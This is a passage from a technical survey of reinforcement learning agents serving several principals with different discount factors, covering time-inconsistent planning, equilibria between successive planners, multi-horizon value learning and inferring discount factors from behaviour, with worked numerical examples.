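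In Pitis's scheme, the multiplier at each step is a discount factor. Here it is the probability of an observation. If the principals differ in both respects, principal i's weight after t steps is proportional to

wᵢ γᵢᵗ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that principal i assigned to the observations so far. The two effects can work against each other. If principal 1 in the grid world had a discount factor of 0.5 and principal 2 one of 0.9, each successful move would multiply principal 1's relative weight by 1.25 × 5/9 = 0.69. Principal 1 would lose influence despite predicting every move correctly.

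In the model used by Critch and by Desai and colleagues, utility depends on the entire sequence of states, so each principal's utility function can already include a discount factor, and their formula does not need the γᵢᵗ. The γᵢᵗ appear in the weights only if the agent considers future rewards separately from those it has already collected.

The principals view the two kinds of shift differently. In the cake example, Alice and Bob both expect to win, so both welcome a rule under which they might lose their influence. An impatient principal knows from the start that its weight will fall. In return, it benefits early, when the agent plays. In both cases, the principal who loses influence may later want to leave the arrangement. Desai and colleagues checked for this by simulating 100 runs from each point on the agent's path, and found that principal 2's expected reward dropped sharply once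 the agent turned away from that principal's goal.

Principals may also have reason to misreport what they want or believe, which Critch lists as an unsolved problem. They can gain by misreporting their discount factors too. If the impatient principal in the work-and-play problem claims a factor of 0.9, the agent plays forever. That principal's true return then rises from 0.50 to 1.00, while the patient principal's falls from 2.70 to zero.

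In the published NeurIPS reviews of Desai and colleagues' paper, one reviewer doubted that people would insist on a Pareto optimal policy if a less efficient one seemed fairer, and thought it impractical to assume that the agent knows the principals' beliefs. Another objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent knows both models in advance and does not learn from its rewards. Pitis's remedy likewise assumes that the designer knows the discount factors.

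### Later work on the theorem

Pitis and two co-authors had stated the impossibility in a 2022 workshop paper, *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, which also connects it to human procrastination. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) cites the workshop paper in a broader study of tasks that ordinary reward functions cannot express. Later researchers appear to have built on the theorem or set it in a wider context. No one seems to have challenged the proof in print or tested the remedy on a learning agent.

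Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, cite the theorem as one reason why an agent that serves several people may need a reward that depends on history. Their own proposal uses history differently, scoring an agent by how well it has served each person at various points in time. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of restaurant, and the score is the product of these counts.

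Over the first ten steps of the work-and-play problem, this rule gives a score of 1 × 9 = 9 for playing once and then working, and 5 × 5 = 25 for five steps of each. Under this rule, the impatient principal's claim to more play grows stronger the longer the agent works, whereas under Pitis's rule it grows weaker, whether or not the agent has ever played. Klassen and colleagues leave open which scoring rule is best, and note that an agent needs some memory of the past to follow one.

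*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops a more general theory for a single decision-maker. It allows preferences to depend on the full history and assumes dynamic consistency, among other axioms. From these it derives a recursive formula in which attitudes to time and risk can depend on the past, and then looks for a smaller state that can replace the full history. Pitis's stored weights replace the full history for a group whose members have ordinary discounted preferences.

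## Treating later decisions as a game

An agent can keep to its first plan if the principals' weights change from step to step. The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and accept that later planners will disagree with earlier ones. Each step then has its own planner, which controls one action and has to predict the later planners' actions. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this approach, known as consistent planning, in the 1950s. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (Deng, Yu and Zhang, 2023) describes it as choosing the best present action subject to the constraint that no future self will want to overturn the plan.

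Later decisions can be treated as a game between the planners at different steps, even if one agent carries out all the decisions. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium of this game if no planner can do better by changing only their own action, whatever has happened before. A planner who re-plans assumes that later planners will follow the plan, instead of correctly predicting their choices as a planner in an equilibrium does.

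### The work-and-play problem without memory

Suppose every planner maximises the summed criterion with equal weights, and policies may depend on the step number but not on earlier actions. A planner's choice then has no effect on what happens later. Playing adds 0.5 to the planner's sum and working adds 0.3, so playing is better at every step. The only equilibrium is to play forever, which is worth 1.00 to every planner.

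Re-planning also leads to playing forever, but a planner that re-plans wrongly expects 3.20 each time. In the equilibrium, every planner correctly expects 1.00 but cannot improve on it by changing its own decision alone. All of them would prefer working forever, which is worth 3.00 at every step. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each planner gains a little by playing and loses much more because the others play too.

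### Equilibria that use memory

The planners can do better if their choices can depend on the past. One such rule is "work as long as everyone has worked so far, and otherwise play forever". A planner who follows it gets 3.00, while one who plays instead gets 0.5 now and sets off endless play, for a total of 1.00. The threatened endless play is itself an equilibrium, because no single planner gains by working once everyone expects it.

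The same threat supports many other paths. It is enough that every planner who is due to work expects at least 1.00 from doing so:

| Path | Worth at the first step | Lowest worth at any later step |
|---|---|---|
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Alternate, starting with play | 2.09 | 1.91 |
| Play ten times, then work forever | 2.05 | 2.16 |
| Play forever | 1.00 | 1.00 |

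The path in the first row is the plan that an agent would follow if it could bind itself, so an equilibrium with memory can achieve everything that commitment achieves in this problem. But it can also produce much worse results. Alternating gives the impatient principal 0.67 and the patient one 1.42, while playing twice and then working gives them 0.75 and 2.43. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't rank the rows, so someone has to select one and make sure that all the planners expect it.

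Under these policies, the agent has to remember whether any planner has broken the rule, because the threat depends on it, so a step counter alone is not enough memory. The threatened punishment can be temporary. If a planner plays out of turn, three further steps of play are enough, because four steps of play followed by work are worth 2.91, less than the 3.00 for working throughout. Two further steps are too few, because three steps of play followed by work are worth 3.06. A short punishment also limits the damage if the agent plays by mistake.

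There are two reasons to doubt such threats. First, they need an infinite future. If everyone knows which step is the last, the final planner will play rather than work, regardless of what happened earlier. The planner before that then has nothing to gain by working, and the same reasoning applies at every step back to the first. Second, carrying out the threat hurts the planners who do it. After a lapse, all of them would do better to forget it and go back to work, and the same principals are still there to suggest this.

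### Investing in the hotel

Threats can also fail because they are not severe enough. In the example of Alice and Bob's hotel, expanding immediately is worth 13.00, never expanding is worth 13.50, and expanding at any later date is worth more than 13.50. If a planner waits instead of expanding, the worst that later planners can do in response is never to expand, which is still better for that planner than expanding immediately. Every planner therefore waits, and the only equilibrium is never to expand, with or without memory.

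The result is different if Bob's return has a weight of 0.6 and Alice's still has a weight of 1:

| Years before investing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 12.20 | 12.53 | 12.42 | 12.24 | 12.08 | 11.70 |

A planner now prefers to wait if a later planner will invest within three years, and to invest at once if the wait would be four years or more. In a deterministic equilibrium, the years in which planners are willing to invest must therefore be four years apart. The four such equilibria lead to investment in the first, second, third or fourth year, and are worth 12.20, 12.53, 12.42 and 12.24 respectively to the first planner.

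A planner who re-plans every year always finds it best to wait one more year, so the hotel never expands and the total is 11.70. All four equilibria, in which the planners correctly predict later decisions, are better than that. But the planners disagree about which equilibrium is best, because the planner in the second year would rather leave the investment to somebody else.

No deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium in this version. If the other planners always invest, a planner does better to wait, and if they never invest, a planner does better to invest. The only stationary equilibrium is to invest with probability 25% each year, which makes investing and waiting equally good. More generally, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a finite MDP with the summed criterion has a stationary equilibrium if the planners may randomise.

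### Planners with different discount factors

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies a related game in which each planner has a single discount factor, which may differ between planners. The motivating example is a person who becomes more patient with age and knows it. The model would also fit an agent that serves one principal after another. It does not cover the summed criterion, under which every planner has the same preferences and uses several factors at once.

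In one of their examples, predicting later decisions leads to an action that no planner would choose if it controlled the whole future. The first planner has a discount factor of 0.1, and all later planners have a factor of 0.8. If the first planner controlled every step, the agent would stay in its initial state. However, the later planners would leave that state by an action that gives no reward at first. The first planner therefore takes a reward of 4 and moves to a state that gives a reward of 3 at every later step. The later planners would not have chosen this move from the initial state either.

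Lattimore and Hutter had earlier proved that such a game always has an equilibrium, but their proof gave no way to compute one. Gan and colleagues show how to construct one for finite MDPs when the planners' discount factors converge to a limit, provided that limit is not one of the finitely many factors at which two genuinely different policies tie for best. Under these conditions, all the planners have the same optimal policies after some step T, so the equilibrium can use one of these from then on.

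The algorithm works backwards from step T. The planner at step T − 1 takes the long-run policy as given and chooses the best action in each state. The planner at T − 2 takes both the long-run policy and that choice as given, and so on. Each planner evaluates the later choices with its own discount factor, so the algorithm cannot simply reuse the next planner's values. The amount of computation grows with the square of T.

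Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem. The problem remains hard even when the discount factor has one value up to step T and is 0 afterwards. The difficulty comes from very large values of T, because a 20-digit number takes little space to write down but creates an enormous number of planners. This source of hardness disappears if T is small enough to write out as a row of T marks in the problem's description.

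An ε-equilibrium, in which no planner can gain more than ε by deviating, is easier to guarantee than an exact equilibrium. One exists whenever the discount factors converge, even if their limit is a tie. If the limit is below 1 by a known margin, Gan and colleagues can compute an ε-equilibrium by treating the factors as constant once they are close to their limit. The running time then depends mainly on how soon they get that close. Ignoring distant rewards would not be enough, because there would still be infinitely many planners, each influencing the ones before.

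### Stopping on behalf of a group

Deng and colleagues consider a planner who acts for many people with different discount rates and whose only decision is when to stop, such as when to exercise an option to sell an asset at a fixed price. The planner calculates the expected discounted payoff under each person's rate, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages over the group. If φ leaves the values unchanged, this is a summed criterion in which everyone receives the same payoff. If φ is concave, so that an increase counts for less when the value is already high, the planner gives more weight to impatient members.

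A policy here is a set of states in which to stop. Deng and colleagues start with any such set and add every state in which stopping at once is better than waiting until the process reaches the set. They repeat this until nothing changes. They prove that the procedure converges to an equilibrium from any starting set when the process is a single quantity that moves continuously and at random, such as a price.

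The game can have many equilibria. Stopping in every state is always one of them, because time is continuous and a planner whose successors will stop immediately gains nothing by waiting. Deng and colleagues therefore look for an optimal equilibrium, one that is at least as good as every other in every state. For the option to sell, they give conditions under which an optimal equilibrium exists and is the one that stops in the fewest states.

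Without those conditions, the answer depends on φ and on the spread of discount rates. In some of their examples, φ caps values at a fixed level. With a high cap, the equilibrium with the fewest stopping states is still optimal. With some lower caps, a different equilibrium is optimal, and with others no equilibrium is best in every state. When none is best in every state, choosing an equilibrium means favouring some states over others, and the planners' preferences do not determine which states to favour.

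### Why policy iteration can go round in circles

In the work-and-play problem, policy iteration failed to maximise the sum, but it ended with an equilibrium policy of playing forever. In each round, the algorithm finds the best action for a planner whose successors follow the current policy, and it stops when no planner can do better by changing its action.

But the algorithm may never stop. In the hotel example with a weight of 0.6 for Bob, if the current policy is never to invest, investing now is worth 12.20 instead of 11.70, so the algorithm switches to investing at every opportunity. Waiting one year is then worth 12.53 instead of 12.20, so it switches back to never investing. This cannot happen in an ordinary finite MDP, because each change of policy increases the value and there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

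A common remedy is to make the policy respond gradually. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/λ) instead of always taking the better one, and the temperature λ controls how random the choice is. With λ = 0.5, starting from a policy of never investing, the probability of investing goes to 73%, 36% and 45% before settling at about 42%. With λ = 0.1, the response is too sharp, and the probability ends up jumping between about 98% and 4%. Smoothing can therefore produce convergence, but to an equilibrium of a slightly different game. In the original game, the equilibrium probability of investing is 25%.

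### Convergence with an entropy bonus

Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, prove that a smoothed version of policy iteration converges for a broad class of problems in continuous time. The agent receives a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. This bonus gives its policy the exponential form above. Their main model allows non-exponential discounting, and a footnote extends it to rewards that depend on the planning date in other ways. These rewards should include a weighted sum of differently discounted rewards.

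In continuous time, a choice that lasts only an instant has no effect. A policy is therefore called an equilibrium if the current planner cannot gain by changing it for a short period, where the gain is measured per unit of time in the limit as the period shrinks to zero.

Huang and colleagues prove that the values in policy iteration converge by showing that the differences between one round's values and the next shrink exponentially. They can't use the usual proofs, which show either that the values keep rising or that they approach the known optimal value, because here values can fall and an equilibrium isn't known in advance to exist. They then prove that the limit gives an equilibrium. The policies also converge exponentially. Within the class of smooth solutions considered, the limit is the same for every permitted starting point.

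The theorem depends on the finite time horizon. In a problem with discrete steps and a known last step, one round of policy iteration makes the last decision correct, the next round does the same for the decision before it, and so on, so the algorithm cannot cycle forever. Continuous time has no last decision, but the proof similarly divides time into short periods and works backwards from the end. The theorem does not apply to the hotel example because that example has no end.

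The other main assumptions are that the rewards and dynamics are smooth, that random noise affects the state in every direction, and that the agent can influence the state's average direction of movement but not the amount of noise. The agent must also know the model. According to Huang and colleagues, the only earlier convergence result of this kind was for one investment problem and required a starting policy close to the equilibrium. Their paper includes no experiments.

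### Learning an equilibrium from experience

*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) develops a method for an agent that does not know how its environment works. The method avoids the entropy bonus because the bonus changes the problem and because random policies are difficult to sample in continuous time. The agent learns a deterministic policy and explores by trying nearby actions.

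The method replaces the game with an ordinary control problem that has a modified reward. In the work-and-play problem, for example, one can use a single discount factor of 0.9 and the reward

r₁ + r₂ − 0.4V₁,

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the impatient and patient principals, and V₁ is the impatient principal's return from the next step on. The correction is needed because a factor of 0.9 would multiply that return by 0.9, while the planner multiplies it by only 0.5.

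V₁ depends on the policy the agent is trying to find, so the agent starts with a guess, say V₁ = 0. Play then has a modified reward of 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays forever. Under this policy, V₁ is 1.00, which changes the modified rewards to 0.1 and −0.1. Playing forever is still best, so V₁ stays at 1.00. As a check, a reward of 0.1 per step with a discount factor of 0.9 is worth 1.00, which equals V₁.

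Guo and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a policy and a set of predictions that agree in this way correspond to an equilibrium of the original problem. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy with the predictions held fixed, by small steps in the direction that increases the modified return, and updating the predictions to fit the new policy. They prove convergence for the repeated updating of the predictions, but not for the whole loop.

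They tested the method on two investment problems. In the first, an investor wants high expected final wealth with low variance. After 10,000 episodes, the learned policy and values were close to the known solution, and the method was faster, more accurate and more stable than a learning method with random policies. In the second, a portfolio has to track a target under non-exponential discounting. The results were again close to the theoretical solution, but they varied more between runs than with exponential discounting.

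These tests are favourable because the designers already knew a lot about the solutions. In the first problem, they gave the learned functions exactly the right mathematical form, and in the second, they used the known structure of the solution to design the neural networks. The experiments show that the updates can find an equilibrium when its form is known, but they provide little evidence about problems where the form is unknown or where several principals want different things.

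### Equilibrium or commitment

An equilibrium needs no binding plan and does not give the first planner authority over later ones. In the work-and-play problem, the impatient principal keeps the same weight at every step instead of losing influence. But the outcome is not necessarily fairer. The equilibrium without memory gives the impatient principal its best possible return, 1.00, and the patient principal a return of zero. Under the binding plan, the impatient principal gets 0.50 and the patient one gets 2.70.

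An equilibrium can even be worse for both principals. Suppose the agent can also work with frequent breaks, which gives the impatient principal 0.3 and the patient one 0.23. The sum of 0.53 is higher than for play or uninterrupted work, so the only equilibrium without memory is to take breaks forever:

| Plan | Impatient principal | Patient principal | Summed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with breaks forever | 0.60 | 2.30 | 2.90 |
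| Play twice, then work without breaks | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

At the first step, both principals prefer the plan in the second row. Every later planner also gets a larger sum from it, 3.20 at the second step and 3.00 from then on. A rule with memory could support this plan, because a planner who deviated would get only 2.90 if everyone then took breaks forever. Without such a rule, the planners' freedom to choose leaves all of them worse off.

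A designer who can fix the agent's policy permanently doesn't need to accept this loss, unless they think later planners should have a say. But if the principals can change the agent's instructions at any time, a plan they will later want to abandon may not last, so its value at the first step is a poor guide to what they will get.

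## Learning with many discount factors, and inferring them

Most of the exact methods described so far require the designer to know the transition probabilities and every principal's discount factor. Some learning algorithms already use many discount factors inside one agent, usually for a single reward function. They can also serve several principals, but only if the agent learns and adds the values correctly. A designer who doesn't know the discount factors can sometimes infer them from behaviour.

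### One network, many discount factors

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, trained a neural network to predict returns for many discount factors at once. Most of the network is shared across discount factors and turns the state into a list of features. Each discount factor has its own small final layer, called a head, that turns these features into a value for every action, so adding a discount factor takes little extra computation.

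After each step, the agent updates all the heads from the same experience. Much as in ordinary Q-learning, it moves head i's estimate Qᵢ(s, a) toward

r + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′),

where a′ is some action in the next state s′. For several principals, head i would use principal i's reward rᵢ instead of r. Fedus and colleagues mention two earlier projects with separate rewards. Edwards, Littman and Isbell (2015) divided a reward into components with their own discount factors, and Burda and colleagues (2018) used one factor for a game's rewards and another for rewards that the agent generates itself to encourage exploration.

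### Hyperbolic discounting from ordinary values

The purpose of the many heads was to build an agent with hyperbolic discounting, which gives step t a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive number k. Q-learning cannot learn such values directly, because the Bellman equation requires every step of delay to reduce a reward's value by the same proportion. But the hyperbolic weight is an average of ordinary ones:

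1/(1 + kt) = ∫ gᵏᵗ dg, with g running from 0 to 1.

For any fixed g, gᵏᵗ is ordinary discounting with the factor gᵏ, so the hyperbolic value of any policy is the average of its ordinary values for all these factors. With k = 1, this matches the earlier example of a large group with evenly spread discount factors.

A network can have only finitely many heads, so a finite sum has to replace the integral. With k = 1 and the factors 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, each weighted by 0.1, the sum gives step 1 a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.50, and step 50 a weight of 0.0005 instead of 0.02. A finite sum eventually shrinks like the powers of its largest factor, and Fedus and colleagues choose more factors close to 1 than even spacing would give.

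Hyperbolic discounting can also describe an agent that faces an unknown risk. Suppose the agent survives each step with probability e^(−λ), where λ stays the same throughout an episode but is unknown to the agent. If λ has an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving to step t is 1/(1 + kt).

### Pathworld and Atari games

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one path to follow. Path i is i² steps long and ends with a reward of i. The agents trained without risk, and the researchers then compared their predictions with the expected rewards when every step carried a risk of dying, with k = 0.05. For path 4, the expected reward is 4/(1 + 0.05 × 16) = 2.22, while an agent with a single discount factor of 0.975 predicts 2.67.

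The hyperbolic agent's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with between 0.566 and 2.809 for agents with one discount factor. However, the agent with a factor of 0.975 also chose the correct path, so the hyperbolic agent's more accurate predictions did not lead to a better decision here. Their accuracy also depended on a good estimate of k. With k = 0.025 and k = 0.2, the hyperbolic agent's errors were 0.814 and 1.281, both worse than the best agent with one factor. When the risks came from a uniform distribution instead, its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the agent with a factor of 0.975.

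Pathworld cannot show what happens when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Surviving is evidence that the risk is low, as it was for the project with an unknown survival rate. An agent that reapplies the original weights at every step ignores this evidence.

The second test used 19 randomly chosen Atari games, with three training runs per game. The hyperbolic agent improved on Rainbow, a strong agent at the time, in 14 of them. Fedus and colleagues then trained another agent that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using only one discount factor. It did about as well, so the improvement seems to have come from learning many values rather than from hyperbolic discounting. Learning many values probably helped the network find useful features.

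### Splitting one value by time scale

A related method, TD(Δ), divides a single principal's value into parts. The agent learns the value for a small discount factor and the differences between the values for successively larger factors. These parts add up to the value for the largest factor. Fedus and colleagues credit the method to concurrent work by Romoff and colleagues.

For two factors γ₁ < γ₂ and a fixed policy, let W be the difference V₂ − V₁. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the reward and leaves

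W(s) = (γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W(s′),

averaged over the possible next states. With a reward of 1 at every step and factors of 0.5 and 0.9, V₁ is 2 and V₂ is 10, so W is 8. The equation gives the same result: 0.4 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 8. The short-term part depends on fewer future rewards, which makes it easier to learn.

All the parts have to belong to the same policy, because the rewards cancel only if both values use the same actions. The agent still maximises one return with one discount factor, γ₂, so this method neither creates nor resolves a conflict between time preferences. An agent with several principals could use it to learn each principal's value separately.

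### Which policy each value belongs to

The formula for hyperbolic values also assumes one fixed policy. But Fedus and colleagues describe learning each value with standard Q-learning, where the next action a′ is the one with the highest value according to the same head. Each head then learns the value of the policy that is best for its own discount factor. If these policies differ, the weighted sum of the values is not the value of any policy.

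In the work-and-play problem, the impatient principal's head learns that the future is worth 1.00, because it assumes that the agent will always play. The patient principal's head learns that it is worth 3.00, because it assumes that the agent will always work. With equal weights, the values for the first step are:

- Play: (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.00) + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.70
- Work: 0.5 × 1.00 + (0.3 + 0.9 × 3.00) = 3.50

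The agent plays. The state has not changed, so it makes the same comparison at every later step and plays forever. It predicts 3.70, which is more than the 3.20 that the best plan achieves, but it gets 1.00.

The heads assume different future actions, and the weights do not change with time. A designer can correct either problem or both. In the table, "updated" means multiplying each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step.

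| Future actions assumed by the heads | Weights | Play at first step | Work at first step | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each principal's favourite | Fixed | 3.70 | 3.50 | Plays forever |
| Each principal's favourite | Updated | 3.70 | 3.50 | Plays once, then works |
| The same for all | Fixed | 1.00 | 0.80 | Plays forever |
| The same for all | Updated | 3.20 | 3.00 | Plays once, then works |

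The third row is the equilibrium without memory. In the second row, the agent acts correctly even though its predictions for play and work are both too high. Its actions never change the state, so both errors are 0.50 and do not change which prediction is higher.

In other problems, updating the weights is not enough. Suppose an agent stands between two doors. The left door gives 1 to the first principal, the right door gives 1 to the second, and going through either ends the task. The agent can also wait. Both principals have a discount factor of 0.9. Either door is worth 1 in total, but waiting appears to be worth 1.8, because the first principal's head is computed as if the agent will go left at the next step, and the second principal's head as if it will go right. So the agent waits forever and neither principal gets anything. Updating the weights doesn't help, because the discount factors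 are equal and the ratio of the weights stays the same. If both heads were computed with the same next action, waiting would be worth only 0.9 and the agent would go through a door.

### Learning with weights that change

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues the research on agents with several horizons. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) corrects both problems. Its network receives the step number as an input, and all the heads use the same next action in their updates, the one with the highest weighted total at the next step. The heads' weights follow the rule that Millner and Heal derived for time-consistent groups.

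Moghimi and colleagues argue that the 2019 agent restarts its discounting at every step, so its policy may not be optimal for any fixed objective. They credit Schultheis and colleagues (2022) with showing that non-exponential discounting requires time-dependent policies. The new agent instead follows the plan that is best from the first step, so the objection to other binding plans applies to it too.

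They also give an exact method for problems with a known last step. It needs no heads and works for any discount function d(t) that starts at 1 and never increases. The agent plans backwards from the end and, at each step t, multiplies the return from the next step by d(t + 1)/d(t). For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, this multiplier is 1/2 at step 0 and 10/11 at step 9.

### Adding aversion to risk

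A risk-averse agent also needs to know what it has already collected. Moghimi and colleagues record this as a "stock", the discounted sum of past rewards divided by the current discount weight. This division puts the stock on the same scale as the future return, and together they determine the total outcome as judged from the first step.

A small example shows how risk and time interact. The agent has to choose one of six targets, and more distant ones take longer to reach. The nearest pays 40 or nothing with equal probability, the fourth always pays 20, and the farthest pays 40 or 30. The best choices, numbered from nearest to farthest, are:

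| Attitude to risk | Exponential discounting, factor 0.8 | Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Target 2 | Target 1 |
| Moderately averse | Target 3 | Target 5 |
| Strongly averse | Target 4 | Target 6 |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target, and the risk-averse agents later ones, than exponential discounting does. The first two targets give their rewards at steps 1 and 3, and waiting from one to the other reduces a reward's value by 50% under hyperbolic discounting and 36% under exponential discounting. The fourth and sixth targets give theirs at steps 7 and 11, and that wait reduces the value by 33% under hyperbolic discounting and 59% under exponential discounting. The agents move in opposite directions because the risk-neutral agent is choosing between early gambles, while the risk-averse agents prefer the safer, later targets.

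This method would need to change to handle several principals. The algorithm describes each head's return by a list of quantiles, from worst to best. It adds the heads' lowest quantiles together, then the next lowest, and so on, as if all the returns rose and fell together. This is plausible when every head predicts the same stream of rewards, but it can be badly wrong when principals have opposing interests. If a coin toss decides which of two principals gets 10 and which gets 0, the total is always 10, but adding the quantiles gives totals of 0 and 20. An agent averse to risk in the total would then avoid a gamble that does not affect the total. Moghimi and colleagues note that utility functions with a separate term for each time scale would require learning the joint distribution of the returns. The problem does not arise for a risk-neutral agent, because only averages matter to it.

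In problems without a last step, hyperbolic discounting causes another difficulty, because the multiplier d(t + 1)/d(t) approaches 1 and the usual proofs of convergence fail. Moghimi and colleagues therefore keep the multiplier constant from some step T on. They prove that a risk-averse agent then loses little by switching at T to a stationary, risk-neutral policy. For one standard measure of risk, the loss is at most

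βΔ²D²/8,

where β is the degree of risk aversion, Δ is the range of possible rewards and D is the sum of all discount weights from T on. If β and Δ are 1 and D is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.00125. The bound does not include any loss from changing the discount function itself.

### What the 2026 experiments found

In one experiment, an investor starts with 100 and can spend 100 on a goal halfway through or 150 on a goal at the end. With 30 periods and a later goal worth twice as much as the early one, a risk-neutral agent with hyperbolic discounting achieved the early goal in 44% of simulations, compared with 28% for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and 23% for one that did not discount. Moghimi and colleagues conclude that exponential discounting fails to capture preference reversals. The experiment does not establish this, because the two goals are the only rewards and a risk-neutral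 agent's plan therefore depends only on their relative weight. Their hyperbolic function gives the later goal 0.70 times the weight of the earlier one. A constant discount factor of about 0.976 gives the same ratio, so it would lead to the same plan.

The main experiment used 50 Atari games, with hyperbolic discounting, ten heads and no aversion to risk. The researchers trained each agent three times per game, for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. They compared the new agent with four others:

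| Other agent | Did it see the step number? | Games in which the new agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten factors, fixed weights | No | 39 | 18.1% |
| Ten factors, fixed weights | Yes | 33 | 8.0% |
| Ten factors, acts on the largest only | No | 36 | 17.0% |
| One factor of 0.99 | No | 40 | 51.3% |

The first two rows suggest that part of the improvement comes from seeing the step number. The second row is the fairest test of the changing weights, and they still do better there. But time consistency may not be why they do better. The scores are average rewards per game, apparently without discounting, so they favour far-sighted play, and the new agent becomes more far-sighted during a game as its weights shift toward the larger discount factors. It would be useful to also compare it with an agent that sees the step number and always acts on the largest factor.

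This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing Pitis's changing weights on a learning agent, but all the heads had the same reward function. The extra heads added less than 5% to the training time. With separate rewards, the agent would also have to learn to balance principals who want different things, and there is no experimental evidence yet on how well it would do that.

### Inferring discount factors from behaviour

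Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from the behaviour of experts, the people or agents pursuing it. Most methods assume that the experts' discount factors are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, doctors in an intensive care unit may all want a patient to recover but differ in how soon they take the patient off a ventilator.

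Discount factors are hard to infer from choices because impatience and a small future reward can lead to the same choice. If someone takes a reward of 6 now instead of a larger reward L at the next step, this shows only that γL is less than 6, where γ is their discount factor. L could be 10 and γ 0.5, or L 20 and γ 0.25. If a second person with the same reward function waits, that person must have the higher discount factor, but both factors could still have many values.

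More detailed behaviour gives more information. Suppose expert k acts partly at random and chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/λ). The probabilities then reveal differences in value:

λ log πₖ(a | s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s′) + γₖVₖ(s′) ] − Vₖ(s),

where πₖ(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and r(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′. For any guess at the discount factors, these equations are linear in the unknown rewards and values. With K experts, S states and A actions, there are KAS equations and (K + 1)S unknowns. Each additional expert adds AS equations but only S unknowns, so a wrong guess becomes more likely to produce a contradiction.

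In a toy problem with four states, Yao and colleagues tried pairs of different discount factors on a grid with a spacing of 0.01. With two experts, every pair was compatible with some reward function, but about 40% of these functions lost more than half of the achievable value in new environments. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, both there and in two small grid worlds. This test used the experts' exact action probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

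### The two algorithms

The first algorithm is for experts who always choose the best action. A standard method for one expert is to find a reward function that maximises the advantage of the expert's actions over the alternatives. Adding up these advantages over several experts can fail. In the toy problem, it gave two of the three experts a discount factor of 1, although their behaviour differed, so their factors must have differed too.

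Yao and colleagues avoid this by solving two linear programmes for each guess at the discount factors. The first finds a reward function that makes the experts' actions strictly better than as many alternatives as possible. The second maximises the smallest of these advantages, with a penalty for large rewards. Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure, then uses the results to choose the next guess.

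The second algorithm is for experts who act partly at random. It looks for the most random policy that matches certain averages of an expert's behaviour. When the discount factors are known, this is equivalent to finding the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely, which is easier to compute. When the factors are unknown, the two problems are not equivalent, and the most likely solution may not reproduce the experts' policies. The algorithm therefore guesses the factors, solves the easier problem for that guess, checks whether the result matches the experts, and uses Bayesian optimisation to improve the guess.

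Both algorithms ranked the experts correctly by patience in all three test problems, but their estimates of the discount factors were often wrong. In the toy problem, the second algorithm estimated factors of 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98, while the true ones were 0.30, 0.50 and 0.95. Across the three problems, it overestimated eight of the nine factors and got the ninth, which was 0, right. It may overestimate them because its measure of randomness increases with the discount factor, so it favors higher guesses when several match the experts closely enough.

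The learned reward functions did better. In 100 randomly changed versions of each problem, agents that used them lost at most 4% of the achievable value on average, except in the toy problem with the second algorithm, where they lost 21%. But each test used the same discount factor with the true and the learned reward function, so it did not measure the effect of errors in the estimated factors. An agent that maximises the summed criterion would need the factors themselves, because it could not work out from their correct order alone when to stop playing and start working.

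### When the rewards differ too

Yao and colleagues leave the case of different reward functions to future work, but a step in one of their proofs shows how hard it is. Suppose an expert has reward function r, discount factor γ and optimal values V. For any other discount factor δ, define a new reward function

r′(s′) = r(s′) + (γ − δ)V(s′).

Then r′(s′) + δV(s′) equals r(s′) + γV(s′), so every action has the same value as before and the same policy is optimal. Therefore, if each principal can have any reward function, behaviour in one environment reveals nothing about their discount factors. Observing more principals doesn't help, because each has their own unknown reward function.

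For example, suppose someone can take 6 now or enter a waiting room and receive 10 at the next step. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 who is indifferent to the waiting room values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9. A person with a factor of 0.5 who enjoys the waiting room, with a reward of 4 for each step there, values waiting at 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Both choose to wait, and they would still agree if the immediate reward changed.

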